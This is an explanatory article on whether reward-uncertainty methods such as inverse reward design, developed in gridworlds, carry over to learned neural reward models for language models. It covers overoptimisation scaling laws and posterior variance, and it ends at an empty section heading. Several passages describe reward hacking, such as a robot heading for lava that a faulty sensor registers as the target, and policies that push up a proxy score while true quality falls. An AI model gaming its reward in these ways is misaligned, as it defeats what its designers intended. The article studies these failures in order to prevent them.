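# Can reward-uncertainty methods from gridworlds work with learned reward models?

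## Two kinds of reward function and the question between them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called the agent, to choose actions that earn a high score. The score is computed by a rule called the reward function. Designers sometimes get this rule wrong by forgetting a hazard or by rewarding a measurement that later stops tracking what they cared about. In one family of methods, the agent treats its reward function as fallible evidence of what the designer wanted. It infers a probability distribution over the reward functions the designer could have meant, and acts cautiously where that distribution is wide. Researchers have shown that this works in gridworlds, small simulated maps made of square cells, where the reward is a weighted sum of a few known quantities. Many of the reward functions that train today's language models are instead neural networks that take in a prompt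 and a response and output one number. Whether the methods also work with these networks depends on how the two kinds of reward function differ.

### A reward built from features

The gridworld that Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, used is called Lavaland. A robot moves one cell at a time in four directions, and each cell is dirt, grass, lava or the target. The robot's current cell is the state, a move is an action, and a whole run from start to finish is a trajectory. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward for a trajectory ξ is

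r(ξ) = w·φ(ξ)

where φ(ξ) is a list of features, such as the number of grass cells crossed, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. This is a feature-weighted reward.

Suppose the target is worth 10, each dirt cell −1 and each grass cell −3. A direct route over two grass cells earns 4 and a detour over four dirt cells earns 6, so the robot takes the detour. On a second map, the direct route crosses two lava cells. The designer never thought about lava and left its weight at 0, so the direct route earns 10 and the robot drives into the lava. With a lava weight of −20, that route would have earned −30. Either weight would have produced the same behaviour on the first map, because it had no lava.

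Inverse reward design (IRD) turns that last fact into a probability distribution over the weights w, in which the lava weight is highly uncertain. Because uncertainty about the reward is uncertainty about w, a person can look at the list of weights and see which one is in doubt.

### A reward learned from comparisons

Hand-coded features soon become inadequate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots without them. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a neural network to the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applied the same idea to language. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a six-billion-parameter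 network learned from the resulting pairs.

What connects the network to the human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses a and b,

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the recorded pairs. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as applying this loss to a transformer's output at the last token of the response.

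The output is a single number with no natural zero. Adding 5 to every score changes no predicted preference. Because people only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt changes none either. The InstructGPT team set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

The reasons behind a judgement are missing too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the ideal score as one that approximates w·z, where z lists the dimensions of quality and w their true weights. This is the gridworld formula, but the training label records only which response won, not the dimension that decided it. The InstructGPT contractors also ticked boxes for made-up facts, violent content and harmful advice, but the loss function uses none of them. A standard reward model also outputs its score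 without an error bar, even for a text unlike anything in its training data.

A learned reward model usually computes a weighted sum of features too. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design, in which one linear layer turns the model's final hidden state, a long list of internal activations, into a score. The two kinds of reward differ in their features. Somebody chose the features in Lavaland and knows what each one measures, whereas a learned reward model's features come from training and nobody has named them.

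### Proxy reward, true reward and overoptimisation

The true reward is the function that scores outcomes as the designer or user wants. The agent never sees it and instead gets a proxy reward, which somebody wrote by hand or fitted to data and which may differ from the true one. For language models, even the existence of a true reward is a modelling assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model does not imply that human values are literally a single number.

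Reward overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Measuring it takes many true-reward judgements, and human ones are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model, with six billion parameters, label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. For the optimisation, they used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

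With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy's distribution over responses has moved from the original one. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the peak lies at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then held up in a run with n = 60,000, which makes it more than a curve drawn through known points.

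They also worked out what would happen if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise. If the noise were roughly Gaussian, the gold reward would be lower than the proxy predicted but would keep rising. In fact it fell, so either the noise isn't close to Gaussian or something other than noise is involved. Any method based on uncertainty therefore needs error bars that widen where optimisation takes the policy, since error bars of constant width would not have predicted the fall.

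More data increases the achievable gain, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Under this law, the useful amount of optimisation grows with log M, so doubling that amount requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons. The theory assumes independent Gaussian rewards, an assumption that real responses surely violate, but the law fit the experiments closely (R² of 97% to 99%).

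The gold model in the 2022 experiments was itself a learned reward model, with the same GPT-3 architecture as its proxies. Any blind spot they shared would not have appeared as a fall in gold reward, so the set-up can understate the amount of overoptimisation.

The usual defence is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a reference policy. It does not use uncertainty about the reward. The InstructGPT team added one to limit overoptimisation. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the reference policy, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

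Researchers now use other kinds of proxy alongside learned reward models. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution or run the code against tests. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes using a language-model judge to assess a response against a rubric of explicit criteria, then combining the marks into one number with a formula. Researchers use these alternatives partly because they are dissatisfied with single-number reward models, which *C2* (2026) describes as sensitive to superficial features and poor at generalising to new domains. But the alternatives are proxies too. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) note in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that mathematics checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and that unit tests never cover everything.

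### Ignorance and disagreement

A predicted preference of 50% can mean that people would split evenly between the two responses, or that the reward model was trained on nothing like them and a hundred more labels would move the figure to 95%. The second case is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of evidence and shrinks as evidence arrives. Only this kind of uncertainty gives the agent a reason to suspect that its proxy is wrong and to ask for help.

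Labellers often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and other contractors' choices with 69.6%. So on familiar material, much of the apparent model error may be disagreement between labellers. Christiano and colleagues accounted for some of this in their formula by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. None of these figures measures the model's uncertainty about unfamiliar material. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the gap between two scores, so it cannot distinguish that uncertainty from labeller disagreement.

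### Four parts and three claims

Any method for reasoning about an uncertain reward needs a hypothesis space (the reward functions considered possible), an observation model (the probability of the evidence if a given reward function were true), an inference method, and a decision rule. Inference produces a posterior, which is the distribution over reward functions given the evidence. Ordinary training with a learned reward model fits the same scheme, though one part is nearly empty.

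| Part | IRD in Lavaland | Ordinary training with a learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis space | All weightings of the specified features | All functions the network can express |
| Observation model | Designers tend to write proxies that do well, by the true reward, on the training map | Bradley–Terry |
| Inference | Approximate posterior over the weights | One best-fitting network, no posterior |
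| Decision rule | Best trajectory under the worst reward in a sample from the posterior | Highest score, often minus a KL penalty |

These parts can be used separately. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) keeps linear rewards and adapts IRD's observation model to several proxies, each written for its own environment, but its robot maximises expected reward, while the Lavaland robot guards against the worst case. IRD also doesn't need linear rewards in principle. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only a prior over the space of true rewards and a feasible way to approximate the posterior. For a network with billions of parameters, the second requirement is the harder one to meet.

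So the question of whether these methods can work with learned reward models breaks into three claims:

1. Researchers can compute a usable posterior over the rewards that a large network can express.
2. That posterior is wide where the proxy is wrong.
3. An agent that acts on the posterior earns more true reward than one that simply maximises the proxy.

A reward-uncertainty method has to compute a posterior, include the true reward in its hypothesis space, and act well on the uncertainty, and it can fail at any one of these while succeeding at the others. Computation was already hard in Lavaland, where the exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every alternative proxy the designer might have written. A perfectly computed posterior can still be confident and wrong if the true reward lies outside the hypothesis space. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if they had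 encoded terrain as RGB colour values, probably no linear reward in their space would have represented the true one well. Even a posterior that is uncertain in all the right places may not help if the agent uses it badly. An agent that maximises expected reward behaves as if the average of the candidate rewards were certain to be the true one, while an agent that plans for the worst case avoids a giant pot of gold along with the lava. Shang and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that some errors in a proxy speed up the gain in true reward, so finding the errors and avoiding all of them is not guaranteed to help.

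### An open question since 2017

Doubts about scaling reward-uncertainty methods date back to the early work on learned reward models. Christiano and colleagues (2017) wrote that it was unclear whether an earlier method, which ran Bayesian inference over a reward based on hand-coded features, could extend to complex tasks or cope with real human feedback. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wrote that a reward model should have good uncertainty estimates, so that the agent could defer to a human or act cautiously on strange inputs. They judged that the deep learning of the time could not provide good enough estimates for inputs far from the training data.

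Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of the IRD paper, was no more optimistic about his own approach. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he said that tracking the kinds of uncertainty one would want in systems advanced enough to pose a threat was "beyond the capability of current inference systems". He still expected benefits for nearer-term systems, and concluded that the field should invest heavily in estimating uncertainty about what people want.

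That September, Rohin Shah commented on *Immobile AI makes a move* (Armstrong, 2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He wrote in one sentence that at least one project at CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, had tried to scale up IRD but that it "proved challenging to get working". He did not say which part of the method had failed. Adam Gleave replied that IRD is attractive because it gives an explicit distribution over possible rewards, but that Bayesian learning from demonstrations or preference comparisons would also do this. Shah agreed, and added that he did not think anyone at CHAI had experience with deep Bayesian versions of either.

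## How inverse reward design works in a gridworld

Shah did not say why IRD was so hard to scale, but the calculation, which is small enough to follow on a gridworld map, suggests some reasons. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with a designer who has a true reward in mind, a training environment where she expects the robot to work, and a range of reward functions she could write. She writes a proxy reward that makes the robot behave well in that environment. IRD works backwards from the proxy to the true reward, using the training environment and a model of how the robot responds to a reward.

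In the 2021 AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a company that builds robots to tidy living rooms. The company fills a warehouse with mock homes, as varied as it can make them, and its roboticists adjust the reward until the robot behaves well in all of them. The company then puts the robot in real houses. The finished reward is strong evidence of what the company wants in homes like the mock ones, but weak evidence about anything the warehouse lacked. Someone who saw the reward but not the warehouse could not tell which parts of the reward to trust.

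People interpret speech in much the same way. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said "all". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe IRD as the same kind of inference applied to reward functions, so it has to consider the proxies that the designer could have written but didn't.

### From a proxy to a posterior

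IRD rests on the assumption that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward when the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores higher under the true reward. Three steps turn this assumption into a formula.

1. Predict what the robot does in training. With proxy weights w̃, it takes trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)), so it usually takes a high-scoring route and sometimes a slightly worse one.
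2. Average the features over those routes. The result, φ̃, is a list of expected feature counts, such as 3.8 dirt cells and 0.1 grass cells.
3. Score that behaviour by the true reward. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the average score is w*·φ̃, where w* stands for the true weights.

The designer then writes w̃ with probability

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

where β is a measure of her skill. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and as β grows she almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over the true weights:

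P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, the probability of the weights w before anyone sees the proxy. The normalising constant Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃) over every proxy the designer could have written, with each proxy's own φ̃.

On the training map from earlier, the direct route crosses two grass cells, the detour crosses four dirt cells, and both end at a target worth 10. For simplicity, suppose that β = 1 and that the designer could write only two proxies, one that always sends the robot along the direct route and one that always sends it along the detour. She wrote the detour proxy. If the true weights are −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, the detour is worth 6 and the direct route 4, so the probability of her writing that proxy is e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴), or 88%. If the true weight for grass is also −1, the detour is still worth 6 but the direct route is worth 8, and the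 probability falls to 12%. Her choice is therefore about 7 times as likely under the heavier grass penalty. With only two options, this is the same Bradley–Terry formula as before, applied to proxies instead of responses.

The lava weight affects neither route, so the probability of the proxy is the same whatever that weight is. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, the posterior for the lava weight is identical to its prior.

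The method would fail without the normalising constant, Z(w). Suppose the target were worth 100 instead of 10. Both routes would gain 90 points, and exp(β w·φ̃) would grow by a factor of e⁹⁰. Without Z(w), the inference would always favour whichever reward function gives the most points. Dividing by Z(w) keeps the probability of the proxy at 88%, because both routes gain the same amount. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that adding the same amount to the features of every training trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged.

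### The cost of the normalising constant

Z(w) had two terms in the example, but it has infinitely many when the designer can choose any real-valued weights. Each term depends on how the robot would have behaved in training under a different proxy the designer could have chosen, so computing it requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation.

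One is to sample a limited number of alternative proxies, solve the planning problem for each, and add up only those terms. The resulting feature counts do not depend on w, so they can be reused for every candidate reward. The researchers found that including the candidate w itself among the alternatives helped, though it requires solving one more planning problem per candidate. It probably helps because a random sample may well contain no proxy that does well under w, which makes the designer's proxy look like a better choice than it was.

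The other approximation sums over trajectories instead of proxies:

Z(w) = ( ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ )^β

This constant comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. With this change, the posterior is the same as if the designer had written no reward and had instead driven the robot through the training environment β times, with average feature counts φ̃. A higher β, meaning more trust in her skill, is equivalent to more demonstrations. The proxy then affects the posterior only through the behaviour it produces in training, which is close to the central idea of IRD.

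Both approximations still require planning during inference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call planning a bottleneck and suggest using approximate planners, or planners that learn from earlier problems, to handle more complex environments. A shorter list of proxies would also help. *Active Inverse Reward Design* points out that the space of proxies can differ from the space of true rewards. If a designer chose among a hundred simple proxies, Z(w) would have a hundred terms, even if the candidates for the true reward ranged much more widely.

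### Choosing a route

The posterior affects the robot's behavior only when the robot uses it to plan. Suppose again that the training map had no lava, and that three samples from the posterior put the lava weight at −2, 0 and 2. In all three, a dirt cell is worth −0.1 and the target is worth 1. On a new map, two routes lead to the target. Route A crosses three dirt cells and one lava cell, and route B crosses six dirt cells.

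| Lava weight | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.3 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Worst case | −1.3 | 0.4 |

A robot that maximises average reward takes route A and drives over the lava. The average lava weight is 0, the same weight the designer's proxy gave it by default, so inference doesn't change this robot's route. A robot that maximises worst-case reward takes route B.

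Whether avoiding lava is the better choice depends on lava's true reward. Caution gains the robot 1.7 points if that reward is −2 and loses it 2.3 points if it is +2. IRD leaves the robot uncertain whether lava is dangerous, and the robot stays out because its decision rule treats unknown terrain as the worst that the samples allow.

The prior is therefore very important. If it had limited the lava weight to between −0.2 and 0.2, route A would have scored at least 0.5, and even the cautious robot would have taken it. A conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what to do about the prior, and added that there was obviously no universal answer. When the training environment gives no information about a weight, someone has to decide how low it could plausibly be.

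The result also depends on which samples are drawn. With only the samples 0 and 2, route A's worst score would have been 0.7, and the robot would have crossed the lava. Such failures are more likely when there are more unseen terrains. If one sample has lava at −2 and swamp at +2, and another has the values swapped, a route over one cell of each scores 0 in both samples, so it looks safe. If the robot instead takes the worst weight separately at each step, the same two cells score −4. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version substantially more robust. They explain that it needs only one bad sample per terrain, whereas the whole-route version needs a single sample in which every unseen terrain is bad. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, an outcome with the same value under every candidate reward. The example already has one because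 its three samples agree on everything except lava.

### Two tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first tested the method in two versions of Lavaland where the features could identify every relevant difference in terrain. Their training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and their test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They randomly generated the layouts, favouring maps where neighbouring cells match, and randomly drew the proxy's weights. They compared a baseline robot that simply maximised the proxy with two IRD robots that planned for the worst case, one for each approximation of Z(w). For each robot, they measured the fraction of runs in which it entered a lava cell.

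The test with unforeseen terrain resembles the route example: the robot has a feature for lava, but no training map contains any.

In the other test, the robot had two sensors. Each reported whether a cell was grass, dirt or target, which made six features, and the sensors always agreed on the training maps. On the test maps, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as target on the other. This models reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend. If the proxy relies on the sensor that registers lava as target, the baseline robot may head for the lava, especially when it is closer than the real target. But a reward that relied on the other sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so IRD gives it the same likelihood. If the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, a lava cell is worth 1 under one of these rewards and −0.2 under the other.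 The real target is worth 1 under both because the sensors agree on it, so worst-case planning sends the robot there.

The IRD robots did better than the baseline in both tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the results on a bar chart with an axis from 0 to 0.4 and gave no exact values. They write that IRD avoids the lava in the unforeseen-terrain test, but for the sensor test they claim only that the robot goes onto the deceptive cells less. A reviewer asked what the error bars denoted, but the published caption does not explain them.

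The inference and the decision rule work together when the world fits the assumptions. No person wrote the proxies, so the tests are not evidence about real designers. Another reviewer, who recommended accepting the paper, described the environments as "simple toy MDPs" (Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of tasks made up of successive decisions) and wanted to see the method used with a reward obtained from a human. The model of the designer is also simple, since it allows for random errors but not for a consistent bias. If a designer overrated speed on every map, her proxies would all favour fast routes, and IRD would treat her bias as a preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and planned studies with human subjects.

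### One reward per environment

People did write the proxies in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, where Ellis Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan used IRD to make the designer's job easier. A designer who wants a single reward to work on several maps often finds that a change that corrects the robot's behaviour on one map spoils it on another. Ratner's team let people write a separate reward for each map and left it to the inference to combine them:

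P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, map 1) · P(w̃₂ | w, map 2) · …

Each factor is an IRD likelihood with its own normalising constant, which the team estimated by sampling alternative proxies. Multiplying the factors assumes that the designer writes each proxy independently of the others. Combining maps helps because a map without water leaves the water weight very uncertain, and a proxy written for a map with water can reduce that uncertainty.

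The researchers recruited 30 people online for a gridworld study and 60 for a study with a simulated robot arm. Each participant used sliders to set the reward weights, once for all the environments together and once for each environment separately. The gridworld study used five maps. In the other study, the arm had to move around a table, a vase and a person, and the reward had four features based on the arm's distance from the table, the vase, and the person's head and torso. The researchers then measured regret, which is how far the robot's true reward falls short of the best possible, in environments participants had not seen. Averaged over both studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret than writing one reward for all the environments. Participants also rated it as much easier.

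Some of that improvement could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the task. To check, Ratner's team also applied IRD to the single reward that people had written for all five gridworld maps. This lowered its regret, though separate rewards still did significantly better. The result is also evidence for IRD itself, since people wrote the proxies and the robot simply planned with the average of the posterior. The average didn't help in the lava example because the training map held no information about lava. Where the maps do constrain a weight, the average of the posterior can be closer to the true value than the designer's number.

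In follow-up gridworld studies with five relevant terrains, separate rewards tended to do better when each map contained three or four of the terrains, and made little difference when each contained two or all five. People finished faster on maps where many different reward functions would produce the desired route, but regret on new maps was higher afterwards. Maps that are easy to design for are often uninformative, because a proxy that works on them rules out few alternatives.

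In both main studies, the team showed participants the route the robot was supposed to take. This ensured that everyone aimed for the same true reward, but it also removed much of the difficulty, because designers normally have to work out for themselves what good behaviour looks like. Their proxies may therefore be worse evidence than the ones in these studies.

### Terrain weights for an off-road robot

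*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea in a more realistic setting, a simulated 3D village where a wheeled robot has to plan physically possible paths. The method has no proxy reward. Instead, a person drove the robot around part of the village, staying almost entirely on asphalt, and the researchers inferred a posterior over three reward weights, for grass, asphalt and mud. The likelihood is again based on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, so the calculation closely resembles IRD's demonstration-based approximation. The training area had no mud, so mud is the unseen terrain here, as lava is in the gridworld.

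Each weight could be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4³ = 64 possible reward functions, few enough to evaluate one by one. Ellis and colleagues then reduced the posterior to a single reward before sending the robot out. For each terrain, they computed the entropy of the posterior over its weight, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means complete ignorance. If the entropy was at least 0.99, the robot used the lowest weight, −2. Otherwise it used the average. Fixing the reward in advance saves computing power during deployment because the robot doesn't have to plan with several candidate rewards at once.

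They ran the method with a uniform prior, which treats nearly all the weightings as equally likely, and with an informed prior that encodes preferences between terrains. The baseline was ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a single best-fitting reward. Each entry in the table gives the share of the path in mud, then the path's length, both averaged over five runs.

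| Test scenario | Baseline | Uniform prior | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31%, 327 | 21%, 336 | 6%, 343 |
| 2 | 17%, 267 | 0%, 436 | 0%, 431 |
| 3 | 90%, 465 | 0%, 455 | 0%, 493 |

Both Bayesian versions spent less of the route in mud in every scenario and avoided it completely in two. This made the path over 60% longer in scenario 2 but added little or nothing in the other two scenarios.

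The cautious rule never took effect in these results. The entropy for mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, both below the threshold of 0.99, so the robot used the average mud weights, −0.687 and −1.253. With the uniform prior, the average was negative because of the range of permitted values. The numbers −2, −1, 0 and 1 average −0.5, so mud has a negative expected weight even before the robot learns anything about it. The baseline left mud at its starting weight of 0, which ranked it above grass at −0.304. If the permitted values had run from −2 to 2, the Bayesian robot with the uniform prior would also have given mud an expected weight near 0. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a pessimistic prior protects a robot on unfamiliar ground, but it provides hardly any evidence about the entropy rule.

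Lowering the threshold would have triggered the rule, but for grass as well as mud. Ellis and colleagues report that at a threshold of 0.95, the version with the uniform prior would have given both terrains a weight of −2. The driver had mostly kept off the grass, so its weight was uncertain too, with an entropy of 0.974. The robot would then have had no preference between grass, which its driver had chosen to avoid, and mud, which the driver had never come across.

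The method also depends on having few features. Ten terrains with four possible values each would give more than a million reward functions instead of 64. Ellis and colleagues mention Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods, as a possible way to handle larger spaces. The robot must also have a feature for the terrain whose weight is unknown, and this requirement is harder to relax. In these experiments, the simulator supplied the correct terrain label for everything in the cameras' view, including mud that the robot had never driven on. Without that label, the reward function would have had no weight for mud, and the method could not have represented uncertainty about it.

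## What explicit features contribute to the uncertainty

The off-road robot could be uncertain about mud because its simulator labelled mud. A learned reward model has no such labels, so applying IRD to one requires knowing what the labels contributed. In a gridworld, the list of features serves four purposes.

### Four jobs of a feature list

The list of features defines the hypothesis space. The basic version of Lavaland has one feature per terrain, so every way of valuing the terrains corresponds to some set of weights, and the true reward is among the candidates. This is true only if the reward depends on nothing the features leave out. If the designer minds the robot crossing grass only when the grass is wet, no weight on the number of grass cells can express that.

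Features also compress a policy into a few numbers, its expected feature counts, which the inference can reuse for every candidate reward with very little computation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a similar summary that exists for any reward function on a finite map. It is a table of how often the policy is expected to make each transition (a state, an action and the next state), with later transitions counting for less. On a 10-by-10 map with four moves, the table has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 entries, most of them for transitions that can't happen, while terrain features need only four numbers.

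Nobody could write the table down for text. If the candidate rewards are 1,000 separate neural networks, scoring 1,000 responses under all of them takes a million network runs. The shortcut works again if the candidates differ only in their final linear layer, because the average of the final hidden state then replaces the feature counts. This is one reason to use methods that put a posterior on that layer alone.

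Explicit features contribute most to safety by giving each thing the designer left out its own direction in the space of weights. This let the posterior for the lava weight stay as wide as its prior while the evidence narrowed the others, so IRD did not have to detect that lava was strange.

Fourth, explicit features make the prior readable. If the prior says that the lava weight lies somewhere between −2 and 2, a designer can dispute it using what they know about lava. But if it says that each weight in a network's final layer has variance 1, the designer can't tell what that implies about a particular text until someone computes the text's features. The implications also depend on the arbitrary scale of the hidden activations. If the activations were ten times larger, the same prior would make the variance of every predicted reward a hundred times larger.

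### Lavaland without a lava feature

A real robot would not have a feature for a hazard nobody had thought of, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a harder version of Lavaland in which the robot doesn't see terrain types. Each cell gives it 50 numbers, which the simulator draws from a multivariate Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in 50 dimensions) whose mean and spread depend on the cell's terrain. The designer wants target cells to be worth 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, and she forgets that lava might exist.

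She can turn these wishes into a proxy reward in two ways. For the regression proxy, she collects 1,000 samples of the three terrains she knows about and fits a linear function from the 50 numbers to the reward she wants. For the classifier proxy, she trains a classifier to label cells as dirt, grass or target, and gives each cell the reward for its predicted terrain.

With the regression proxy, the results essentially matched those from the tests with explicit terrain features, and the IRD robots avoided the lava. With the classifier proxy, every robot did worse. The baseline robot did worse because it maximises the proxy, and the classifier has to give every lava cell one of three possible labels, so there is a good chance that it labels at least one lava cell on the map as a target.

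The IRD robots had a different problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that IRD learned from behaviour planned on terrain the classifier had already sorted, and that the classifier's output is a non-linear function of the 50 numbers. IRD had to find a linear reward that would reproduce this behaviour, and also work out how uncertain that reward was. Finding a matching reward is much easier with the regression proxy because the proxy is itself linear.

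So a feature doesn't need a name. But the regression result doesn't show that the method works without a separate direction for lava, because the 50 numbers may well have contained one. Whether they did depends on where the simulator placed the four terrain means and how widely it spread the observations around them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't give these values or say how they chose them.

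Lava probably stayed distinct from the other terrains if the means were drawn at random. The means of dirt, grass and target span at most three of the 50 dimensions, and a random fourth vector has on average only 6% (3/50) of its squared length inside that span. A linear reward could use the other 94% to penalise lava heavily without changing the other terrains' average scores. If lava's mean had instead been halfway between those of dirt and target, every linear reward that was right about dirt and target would have valued an average lava cell at 0.55, which is better than dirt.

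The uncertainty also depends on the scatter within each terrain. Individual dirt cells vary in all 50 dimensions, so even a training map without lava gives some evidence about all 50 weights. The uncertainty about lava remains only if lava is far from the other terrains relative to this scatter. Moving the lava mean step by step towards the others would have shown how much separation the method needs.

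### How an embedding can lose the warning

A small calculation shows what happens when the separate direction is missing. Suppose that the posterior over the weights has covariance matrix Σ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each weight, and its other entries record how errors in different weights go together. For an input with features φ, the variance of the predicted reward is

φᵀΣφ

Take a world with dirt, grass and lava, in which each weight starts with variance 1 and is independent of the others. The designer scores dirt 19 times and grass 19 times, and each score contains random noise with variance 1. (Direct scores keep the arithmetic simpler than comparisons or proxies would.)

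With one indicator feature per terrain, each score of dirt adds 1 to the precision of the dirt weight, which is the inverse of its variance. The precision rises from 1 to 20, so the variance falls to 0.05. The same happens to grass. No score covers lava, so the variance of its weight stays at 1, twenty times that of dirt, which gives a cautious planner a clear signal it can act on.

Now replace the indicators with an embedding, a list of numbers that a network has learned to compute from its input. This one has two numbers. Training has placed dirt at (1, 0) and grass at (0, 1), because the scores depended on telling them apart. The network never saw lava in training, and lava happens to land at (0.6, 0.5). There are now only two weights, each with variance 0.05, and the variance for lava is

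0.6² × 0.05 + 0.5² × 0.05 ≈ 0.03

| Terrain | Variance with indicators | Variance with the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Grass | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lava | 1 | 0.03 |

The warning has disappeared, and the model's variance is now lower for lava than for dirt. The calculation counts every score of dirt or grass as partial evidence about lava, so each further score wrongly lowers the variance for lava. After 199 scores of each known terrain, that variance would be 0.003, even though none of the scores were of lava.

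A third dimension might restore the warning, depending on the value the network gives lava there. If dirt and grass both have 0 in that dimension and lava has 0.6, the variance for lava rises to 0.39. If lava has only 0.1, the variance is 0.04, still below that of dirt. The variance grows with the square of the part of lava's embedding that lies outside the directions covered by the scored terrains, so a slight difference between lava and everything else produces almost no warning.

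### When the true reward is outside the hypothesis space

A variance of 0.03 would be right if the true reward were a weighted sum of those two numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn about the same condition in their own method, IRD, which they do not expect to perform well unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward or a reasonable approximation of it. They make this point in their remark about encoding terrain as RGB colour values.

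A numerical example supports the remark. Let the features be the amounts of red, green and blue in a cell, on a scale from 0 to 1. The target is yellow (1, 1, 0), dirt is brown (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and grass is dark green (0, 0.5, 0). The designer wants them to be worth 1, 0.1 and −0.2, as in the harder version of Lavaland. The only weights that achieve this are 1.4 for red, −0.4 for green and −2.9 for blue. Lava is pure red (1, 0, 0), so these weights make it worth 1.4, more than the target. If lava's true value is −20, any weights that give it that value will get at least one other terrain wrong.

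Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the rewards in the hypothesis space, so a reward that starts with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. As the scores for yellow, brown and green cells accumulate, the posterior narrows around those three weights, and therefore around a value of 1.4 for lava. Worst-case planning then offers no protection, because nearly every sample from the posterior makes lava attractive. More testing on familiar terrain would not reveal the problem, because the weights are exactly right for every terrain the designer has scored.

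One response is to enlarge the hypothesis space. A large neural network can express a reward that treats lava as a disaster and leaves everything else unchanged, but it can also express rewards that treat lava as treasure or as dirt, and all of them fit the evidence equally well. The larger space lowers the risk of a confident mistake, but the model's prediction about lava then depends on the prior or on the biases of the training procedure.

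### Differences that data cannot reveal

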